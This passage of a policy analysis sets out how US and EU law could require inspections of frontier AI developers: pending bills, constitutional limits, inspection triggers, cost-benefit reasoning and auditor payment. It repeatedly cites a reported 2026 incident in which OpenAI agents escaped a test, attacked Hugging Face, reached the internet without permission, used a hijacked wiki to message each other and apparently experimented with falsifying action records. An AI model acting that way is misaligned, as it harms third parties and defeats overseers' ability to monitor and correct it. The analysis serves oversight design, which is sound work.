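The *American AI Security Act*, introduced on 10 November by the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would make the NSA's role compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the agency access to a covered model, and information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment, before first releasing it or after substantially modifying it. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

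The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This default partly addresses Dean Ball's worry about officials refusing approval indefinitely, and it stops an understaffed agency from blocking a model by doing nothing. It also gives the developer a reason to answer difficult questions slowly. To prevent that, the period should start only once the NSA has everything it asked for, and should pause while any further request is outstanding.

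Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The argument is fairly strong for weapons, where evaluators may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer, but weaker for faults in a company's containment, which Wijk and colleagues examined without needing such knowledge. The reviews are also tied to release, so they would probably not have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face breach.

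The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Lieu's office, describes a duty to keep the technical means to stop a model's operations, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or slowdown of models that the government considers too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

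The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during red-teaming (simulated attacks) or other structured testing. The attack appears to fall outside it on both counts. The bill also relies on companies to report incidents, within 15 days, and an official cannot order an agent shut down if nobody has noticed it.

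| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; higher tiers by revenue and spending | Foundation models, with rules from the Commerce Department | Over $100 million of computing; at least $500 million a year in revenue from the system |
| Who examines | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | The NSA | Nobody routinely; Homeland Security receives reports |
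| When | Yearly audits; assessments at least every six months or on demand | Before release or after substantial modification | After an incident |
| Internal models | Covered | Not before planned release | Not covered unless offered to others |
| Power to stop | Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk | Release depends on NSA recommendations | Homeland Security |
| Top daily civil penalty | $1 million; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not fixed in the published account | $2 million; $20 million for defying an emergency order |

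An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would involve officials more directly in examining models. Sponsored by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, it would require developers above a computing threshold to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. But its ban on non-compliant deployment would not cover models used only inside the company.

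### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

None of the three bills had reached a floor vote by the end of November. FRONTIER was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a combined package that could get a vote in December. The American AI Security Act was with the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and the Kill Switch Act was with Homeland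 Security. Lieu wanted his bill passed before January. House Democrats have since elected him chair of their caucus, so the bill may well be reintroduced if it lapses.

Even with Democrats in control of Congress, Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat supported the bill, it would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, a Senate bill usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. A party-line version of FRONTIER would therefore be hard to pass, and losing Obernolte would be a serious setback. Democrats also disagree about how far to go. Crowell & Moring lists proposals that range from testing led by NIST to a pause on advanced development until Congress has created a new safety agency.

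### What the Constitution allows

Any federal or state law that sends officials into a laboratory would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes.

The leading case is *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector without a warrant asked to look round a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho. The agency's selection process had picked the firm, and nobody had complained about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused, and the Supreme Court held that the statute could not authorise such an inspection without either consent or a warrant.

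The decision is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because an agency can get this kind of warrant without evidence that the business has broken the law. It can instead show that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of employees in an industry. It can also apply to the judge without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

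"Closely regulated" industries are an exception to the warrant requirement, under conditions set out in *New York v. Burger* (1987). Police officers had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant under a state law on vehicle dismantlers, and had found stolen cars. The Court upheld the law, holding that such inspections require a substantial government interest, a real need to inspect without a warrant, and a statute regular and specific enough to substitute for one. The statute must give owners notice that they will face inspections, and must limit the time, place and scope of those inspections. Under New York's law, officers could inspect only vehicle dismantlers, only during business hours, and only their records and the vehicles and parts on site.

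The Court has since read the exception narrowly. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a city rule under which hotel owners could be jailed for refusing to show police their guest registers on demand. The Court objected that owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing punishment. It said it had treated only four industries as closely regulated (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards) and saw nothing inherently dangerous about running a hotel.

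Frontier AI might become the fifth industry open to warrantless inspection, but a drafter should not count on it. The industry has few rules of its own, and those are recent. The best argument for an exception comes from *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mine inspections. The Court said a new industry could qualify despite its short history of regulation, and gave nuclear power as an example because of its enormous potential hazards. A developer would reply that nobody has shown a comparable hazard from AI. It could add that Congress can protect digital evidence by ordering companies to preserve it, so inspectors would not need to arrive without a warrant.

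These limits may also apply to private inspectors. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. A developer could argue that a verifier is likewise doing the government's work. Under FRONTIER, a very large developer that denied its verifier access could owe up to $1 million a day, and the bill contains no procedure for asking a judge first. It is uncertain whether *Patel* would apply to a verifier that the developer hired, but adding such a procedure would add little burden.

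Trade secrets raise a separate problem under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected when the Environmental Protection Agency used and disclosed health and safety data it had submitted to register its products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets could count as property, but whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted each batch of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for material marked as a trade secret, so violating that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the statute specified how the agency might use the data, and companies that submitted it in return for registration had no such claim.

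### Drafting a power of unannounced inspection

*Monsanto* suggests basing the regime on registration. FRONTIER would already bar a large developer from developing or running a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, and Congress could make consent to inspection a condition of that filing. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) supports this approach, because the Court said that reasonable health and safety inspections attached to a permit or registration will generally not be takings. But registration does not remove the need for a warrant. In *Barlow's*, the government argued that a firm consents to inspection by doing business, and the Court confined that reasoning to closely regulated industries.

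The safest statute would therefore combine the following:

1. **A warrant without notice.** An official could apply privately to a named federal court on either of two grounds. One is a neutral plan, such as a visit to every registered developer once a year on a randomly chosen date. The other is specific evidence, such as an incident report or an employee's tip.
2. **A defined scope.** The statute would list the places, systems and records that inspectors may examine, including test environments, monitoring logs and models in internal use. Training runs continue overnight, so a limit to office hours would need an exception for them.
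3. **Quick review of demands for records and models.** A developer could ask a judge to narrow a demand within a few days, before any penalty began. Meanwhile it would have to preserve everything the demand covered. In *Patel* the Court accepted that officers could guard a hotel's register while the owner sought review, and a secure copy of a company's logs would serve the same purpose.
4. **Terms for secrets.** The statute would state in advance what inspectors may copy, who may see it, how long they may keep it and what they may publish. It would need to cover private experts as well as officials.

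A legislature that wanted inspections without warrants could add them in a separate clause, limited to the largest developers and written to meet the conditions in *Burger*. It should also provide that the rest of the statute survives if a court strikes that clause down, because otherwise one lawsuit could end the whole regime.

Suppose an engineer tells officials on a Monday that AI agents in a test have been leaving messages for each other on an internal server. Under this statute, the officials bring a sworn account to the duty judge that afternoon and get a warrant for the server, the test environment and their logs. They arrive on Tuesday morning. The company must let them in and may not delete anything, but it can spend the rest of the week arguing to the judge that the officials do not need the model's weights.

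## Choosing what triggers an inspection

A *trigger* is any fact or event that allows or requires an authority to inspect. A statute could tie inspections of an AI developer to an engineer's tip, the size of a model, what the model can do, a planned event such as a release, or a date. Most AI laws so far attach milder consequences to their triggers, such as a duty to publish a document or report an incident, but a legislature could use the same wording to start an inspection.

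An official can act on a triggering event only after someone learns that it has happened, so much of the choice between triggers depends on who would know. Anyone can tell when a scheduled inspection date has arrived, but the developer may be the only one who knows that its agents have left a test environment.

### Size

Computing power is a popular trigger because officials can apply it before a model exists. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) accepts that targeting particular abilities would be more direct, but points out that officials often learn of an ability only after a developer has trained or even released the model. A frontier training run also needs a huge data centre and scarce chips, so officials can focus on only five to ten companies.

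This approach assumes that more computing power will keep producing more capable models. Belfield says his proposals would be much less attractive if that failed. The assumption held up well for years. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2 and was far more capable.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the link is weakening. Legislators based their thresholds on pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. By January 2025, when Caputo wrote, developers were reportedly getting disappointing results from larger pre-training runs, perhaps because good text was running short. Meanwhile, "reasoning" models, which do more computing while they work on an answer, were improving quickly.

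Researchers disagreed about whether pre-training had stalled, but a training-compute threshold becomes unreliable once other inputs also matter, even if pre-training still helps. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that using more compute to run a model can raise its effective abilities far beyond what its training would suggest.

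Drafters have fixed part of the problem by counting training cumulatively. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the Act's systemic-risk class once the model's cumulative training passes 10^25 operations, and the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and other later training towards its threshold of 10^26. Neither figure includes the computing power used to run the finished model. A developer could run the same model for longer on each task, or run a thousand copies together, without getting closer to either threshold.

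Revenue and spending thresholds pick out companies that can afford to comply, but they are a poor measure of danger. They can also lag behind a model's release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. On a literal reading, the bill would not cover a new model until at least the following January, however powerful it was.

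A size threshold is better for deciding which developers must admit inspectors than for deciding when inspections should happen, because a large developer crosses it once and then stays above it.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger is tied more directly to the danger. For example, a statute might require an inspection when a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. The AI Act already lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, whatever its size.

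The difficulty is that developers run most of the tests and interpret the results. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which had reached the "high" level for cyber risk in its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that this level required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI did not appear to have in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If a statute also left the threshold, the test and the interpretation to the developer, an inspection would take place only if the developer agreed that one was required.

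A developer can also stay below a capability threshold by testing less thoroughly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a similar incentive with risk assessments. If a company has to report only when it carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company gains by skipping them. Officials could run the tests themselves, but they would then need access to the model before an inspection is triggered as well as after.

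### Planned events

Developers plan training runs, the first internal use of a model and its release in advance, so inspectors can prepare for them. Belfield would first require developers to notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, they might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually they might have to wait for approval before starting the run.

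He also describes a way to detect undeclared runs. An auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for such a run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the work it was doing.

Release is the easiest trigger to define, but by then the company may have used the model internally for months. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR has argued that tying assessments to release also gives companies a reason to rush the assessments. Internal use is an earlier trigger but has no obvious start date, particularly if the developer retrains a system daily.

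FRONTIER lets officials order an extra assessment after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. But it defines deployment as making the model available to outsiders, so the definition seems to miss upgrades to purely internal models. Officials could probably still order the assessment on the more general ground that the risk had changed.

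Inspections triggered by planned events can also miss what happens between them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their abilities, which was not a training run, a first use or a release.

### Evidence of trouble

Incident reports, tips from employees and complaints from outsiders are good reasons to inspect because a hidden problem is much more likely than usual when there has been one. Inspectors can also use them to decide where to look.

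But an incident can trigger an inspection only if somebody notices it. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. A dormant site has few users to complain, and the public learned of OpenAI's involvement only months later, from Reuters, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but a Commission spokesman would not say when.

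This kind of trigger can also penalize careful monitoring. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find and report more incidents than one that barely looks, so it will be inspected more often.

Legislators make the problem worse when they demand too much evidence before a company has to report. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials often can't tell whether an incident involved deception, or increased the risk to the public, until they have the information a report would contain. They propose that companies report events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a safety or security failure. Most of these reports would probably concern minor events, so the reporting duty would have to be light. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports, and giving them more time when an incident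 is not urgent.

### The calendar and chance

Inspections held every quarter or on random dates don't depend on anyone noticing a reason to inspect. Random dates also give the company no chance to hide problems beforehand. But most visits will find nothing, and a visit may come too late.

OpenAI's staff first saw signs of trouble about seven weeks before the attack. One inspection a year on a random date would have had roughly a 13% chance of falling within those seven weeks, and one a quarter would have had a little over a 50% chance. Inspectors would still have had to find and understand the message board.

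A calendar trigger is weaker if the company can set the schedule. California's SB 53 calls for large developers to submit, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the provision, quoted on the state emergency office's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, also allows "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer". Under FRONTIER, a federal official would have to agree to the schedule.

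### When an inspection is worth its cost

An inspection is worth making when

**p × d × L > C**

An inspection is worth its cost when p × d × L is at least C, where p is the chance that the company has a serious hidden problem, d is the chance that inspectors will find the problem if it exists, L is the average loss that finding it would avoid, and C is the full cost of the inspection, including the company's time and any delay. The break-even p, which is the lowest chance of a hidden problem that justifies an inspection, is therefore C / (d × L).

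L includes only the loss that the inspection prevents, so it is easy to overstate. It is zero if the company would have fixed the fault in time anyway, or if nobody can make the company act on the finding.

In an invented example, officials oversee 100 developer-quarters, such as five companies over five years. The company has a serious hidden problem in 10 of those quarters. An inspection costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of finding a problem if there is one. An incident trigger flags five quarters, and the company has a hidden problem in three of them.

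| Invented example | The 5 flagged quarters | The other 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden problems | 3 | 7 |
| Chance of a problem (p) | 60% | 7.4% |
| Cost of inspecting them all | $25 million | $475 million |
| Problems found, on average | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Loss avoided if L is $2 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| Loss avoided if L is $50 million | $75 million | $175 million |

Officials find 1.5 problems on average if they inspect only the quarters flagged by the incident trigger, and 5 if they inspect all 100 quarters. The extra 95 inspections are worthwhile if L is above about $136 million. At $2 billion, the break-even p is 0.5%, far below the 7.4% in the unflagged quarters, so officials should inspect every quarter. At $50 million, the break-even p is 20%, so they should inspect only the flagged ones.

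Knowing more about how well inspectors find problems would not change either answer. With L at $2 billion, inspectors who were half as good at finding problems would raise the break-even p only to 1%. With L at $50 million, inspectors who found every problem would lower it only to 10%, which is still too high. Doubling the cost of an inspection in the first case, or halving it in the second, would not change the answers either.

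People who disagree about routine inspection therefore disagree largely about L and p, and nobody has verified either. A sceptic can point out that the incidents disclosed so far did limited damage. A supporter can reply that L is an average, and that rare disasters may account for most of it. Suppose that 99 hidden problems in 100 would cost $10 million each and the other would cost $200 billion. The average is then about $2 billion, and nearly all of it comes from a kind of event that has never happened.

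There is also little evidence about p. METR's report on 44 incidents at four developers shows that agents do act against their users' intentions, but it gives no rate of serious problems per company per quarter. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it. If there were a serious problem in fewer than 1 in 200 unflagged quarters, routine inspection would cost more than it saved in the example, even with L at $2 billion.

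The rule leaves out deterrence. A company that expects a visit may fix its problems beforehand, which lowers p and makes the visits look wasteful just when they are working. The rule also assumes there are enough inspectors. When the EU's enforcement powers began in August, the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web. A small team may have to start with the inspections that would avoid the most loss for the effort.

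### Existing triggers and the Hugging Face breach

The breach is a good test of the triggers legislators have written. The table treats the two federal bills, as introduced, as if they had been fully in force by summer 2026.

| Law or bill | Would a trigger have fired? | When | On whose report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, for an incident report | Around 20 July; power to examine models from 2 August | OpenAI's |
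| California, SB 53 | No, according to the state | If it had, a report by 4 August | OpenAI's |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as a loss of control | A report by 23 July, possibly by 8 July or earlier | OpenAI's, or a verifier's |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | If it had, a report by 4 August | OpenAI's |

The *AI Act* requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Kodama and Chen. Counting from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered its role, the deadline would have been 25 July. OpenAI seems to have been quicker. The Financial Express, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported that Commission officials said OpenAI had briefed them before going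 public on 21 July.

OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report, because lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model still in testing. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle this, because it covers only high-risk AI systems and not the reporting duty of general-purpose model providers, as Freshfields explains. But the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company in doubt to file one.

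None of this could trigger a compulsory examination in July. From 2 August the Commission could have opened one based on OpenAI's own account, but it appears to have sent only written questions.

The breach did not trigger SB 53's reporting requirement. Jonathan Snow, of the state's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth, deception of the developer by a model, counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

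KQED reads SB 53 as excluding the test that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking and not this kind of deception. The evidence of deception has become stronger since they wrote in July, because outside investigators have reported that some agents experimented with falsifying records of their actions. It would still be hard to prove that the breach demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so their laws would raise the same difficulty.

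*FRONTIER* would probably have worked better because it counts any loss of control, but the bill does not define "loss of control". The 72-hour deadline might even have started before 5 July, in late May, when staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. But staff who thought the behaviour was merely odd would hardly have had a "reasonable belief" that they had lost control. After receiving a report, federal officials could have ordered an extra assessment.

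Under FRONTIER, officials could also learn of a problem in two ways that do not depend on OpenAI's staff. The company's licensed verifier would have to tell them within seven days if it decided an earlier favourable finding no longer held. Hugging Face might have used the bill's public reporting channel by 16 July, but it did not know whose agents had attacked it, so officials would have had to ask every large developer. Those inquiries might have identified OpenAI a few days sooner.

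The *AI Kill Switch Act* excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't set that condition for "other structured testing", and OpenAI had never offered the research model to outsiders. Even if the bill applied, it mentions on-site inspection only to check that a company has obeyed an emergency order. The Department of Homeland Security could also subpoena documents and testimony.

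In all four, the developer's deadline starts when the developer learns of a problem. Only FRONTIER's verifier would have had a realistic chance of raising the alarm before OpenAI understood what was happening.

### Combining triggers

A statute that uses several triggers is less likely to fail completely, because each trigger relies on different people noticing different things. The statute can require companies above a certain size to register and admit inspectors, as long as officials can add a smaller developer whose model does unusually well in tests.

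Routine visits can depend on both planned events and the calendar. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report test scores for their internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A legislature could use the same rule for inspections, so that a company could not avoid a visit by calling every update minor. Each developer would then get four or more visits a year, which is close to inspecting every quarter in the example, so the rule makes sense only if L is fairly high.

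Evidence of trouble can prompt an earlier inspection, but the response should depend on how strong the evidence is. A minor incident might lead to a written question. An evasive answer might lead to a demand for logs, and signs of concealment might lead to an application for a warrant. If the first step takes the company little effort, legislators can set a low threshold for reporting without burdening anyone much.

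Random visits help officials find out how well the other triggers work. In the invented example, officials who can't justify inspecting all 95 unflagged quarters could pick 20 of them at random. They would spend $100 million and find 0.7 problems on average. With L at $50 million, this would avoid about $37 million of losses, so officials would pay a net $63 million to learn more about p. That is worth paying if L might be $2 billion, but not if they are sure it is low.

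The sample is small, though, so officials would have a 45% chance of finding nothing even with problems hidden in 7 of the 95 quarters. Twenty clean inspections should therefore not persuade them to stop. If they find something that a company should have reported, they can visit that company more often, so poor monitoring would lead to more inspections instead of fewer.

A statute combining mandatory reporting with randomly timed quarterly visits would have required OpenAI to report in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission, whether or not its staff thought this mattered. If OpenAI had failed to report, a quarterly visit would have had about an even chance of falling between the first signs of trouble and the attack.

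## Who inspects and who pays

A legislature that requires quarterly visits can employ the inspectors itself, give the job to an industry-funded body, license private firms to do it, or let each developer choose its own evaluator. Only the last of these is already common in AI.

### Government inspectors

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aeroplanes. He wants rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Developers would have to put their largest models through outside tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could worsen those risks. The government could block or withdraw a model that failed.

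Amodei's comparison suggests a government inspectorate, but he would also accept private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The framework Anthropic (2026) released with the essay starts with private evaluators, whom a government team could eventually supplement or replace. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court before imposing a remedy.

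*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would rely first on government inspectors because, ARI argues, no healthy market in private verifiers exists yet. Federal staff would test models, while a standing team like the one that supervises America's largest banks would examine each developer's practices. ARI wants both because a developer might not respond when a test shows that its model has become dangerous, and an examination can reveal that the developer never ran the test.

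Government inspectors don't depend on developers for contracts, and they can get security clearances more easily than private staff. But they are more exposed to politics, as the quick dismissal of the American testing centre's head showed. Hiring them is also hard. ARI suggests using the special pay powers of a national laboratory but doesn't say what the salaries should be.

### A body funded by the industry

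Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a different plan on 14 July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe FINRA as an industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

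The new body would write tests for frontier models and run the security-related ones with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted, a power that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlights.

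Hassabis wants most of the money to come from industry because the body would need to attract excellent researchers and pay for large-scale testing. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day, according to TechCentral. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover". Hassabis's board would include independent experts and open-source representatives, which partly addresses Wheeler's concern, but how well it does so depends largely on who appoints them.

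According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. To set up such a body for AI testing, Congress would have to give another agency similar authority or put the testing under the SEC, whose expertise is in securities.

Industries have sometimes set up good inspectorates themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first TÜV, part of a system that now certifies cars and medical devices. But a factory owner whose boiler explodes loses much of the factory, while an AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model causes, so it has less reason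 to pay for a strict inspector.

### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would have very large developers hire verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. Private firms can pay more than a government and may compete to develop better tests, but a shortage of verifiers could do a lot of damage. The opinion newsletter amuseonx argues that developers will wait months if only a few firms qualify, although it acknowledges that FRONTIER's threshold would spare small laboratories for now. Its proposed remedies are still sensible: published waiting times, written reasons for a rejection, and possibly a right to take valid evidence from one verifier to another.

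ARI proposes phasing in private verifiers. Government inspectors would do all the work at first. In the second phase, each developer would also choose an accredited verifier for each of five areas of risk. In the last phase, the developer would choose one verifier in each area and the government would assign another. Officials would still conduct some examinations, and they alone would judge whether a developer's safety framework was good enough.

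This plan needs many examiners because each developer would undergo ten examinations per cycle, two in each of five areas. With five developers, that makes 50 examinations per cycle. ARI accepts that the private market may never grow enough, in which case the government would keep doing the examinations.

The table compares the four options. Most of its entries are predictions, because no country has run a compulsory regime for frontier AI long enough to provide evidence.

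| | Independence | Expertise | Security clearance | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government inspectorate | Strong towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Limited by pay and hiring | Easiest | Slow to set up | To the legislature and courts |
| Industry-funded body | Depends on the board and on whether companies can withhold money | Can pay well | Through national laboratories | Quick while voluntary | To the agency overseeing it |
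| Licensed verifiers | Weak if developers choose and pay them | Can pay well, but few exist | Firm by firm | Depends on the market growing | To the licensing authority |
| Evaluator chosen by the developer | Weakest | Often good within a speciality | Varies | Fastest | Mainly through the contract |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects inspectors comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat on *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution and sent the readings to the regulator.

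The plants chose and paid their own auditors, under rules that looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

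The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
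4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. In that group, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to look suspicious.

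False reports of compliance were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less common under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The plants also became cleaner. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

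Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They have other evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but they did not randomise it separately. They also raised the money for the pool themselves, so they didn't test whether plants would have accepted a levy. The new system did not make plants more likely to submit an audit. Roughly three in ten failed to submit one each year, some because they considered themselves exempt.

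### What an AI regime could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. A regulator could charge developers a compulsory levy and pay the evaluators from it, as ARI proposes. The evaluators' fees have to cover the work, since an underpaid evaluator has a reason to skip expensive tests.

*Random assignment* is harder because AI evaluators specialise. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all qualified for much the same work. In AI, a team that tests for biological risks may know little about testing whether a model deceives its developer, so a random draw might have only two or three candidates. Anthropic's framework suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases, partly to stop developers from seeking a lenient one. In ARI's last phase, the developer would still choose one of the two verifiers, so that verifier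 would have an incentive to be lenient, although a large difference between the two reports would prompt a review.

Re-checks may work better for AI than for factories, because a saved checkpoint stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. A second team could repeat a test on exactly the same model if the statute required developers to keep the checkpoint and the software around it. Re-checks would be less useful for judgements about conduct, such as whether staff responded sensibly to an alert.

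Paying inspection teams for accuracy is best left out at first, because AI has no agreed measurement to check their results against. A second team's results are an unreliable check, since that team may find less only because it is less skilled. Paying teams to agree could encourage them all to run the same obvious tests. The regulator could instead investigate disagreements and use what it learns when it renews licences.

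The experiment also relied on a regulator that punished bad results. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had acted on them. The system that produced the false reports already certified and rotated auditors, so an AI law that licenses and rotates verifiers but lets developers choose and pay them would repeat Gujarat's mistake.

### Evaluators and developers today

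AI evaluators are scarce and mostly small. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* cites an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of the best known are non-profits, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the assessments OpenAI agreed to in November involves six people from Apollo Research for four months, or two person-years of work. FRONTIER's top tier, by contrast, covers developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

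The imbalance affects the terms evaluators can get. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, asks evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest under its voluntary standard, AEF-1. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed the assessment and ultimately got four days.

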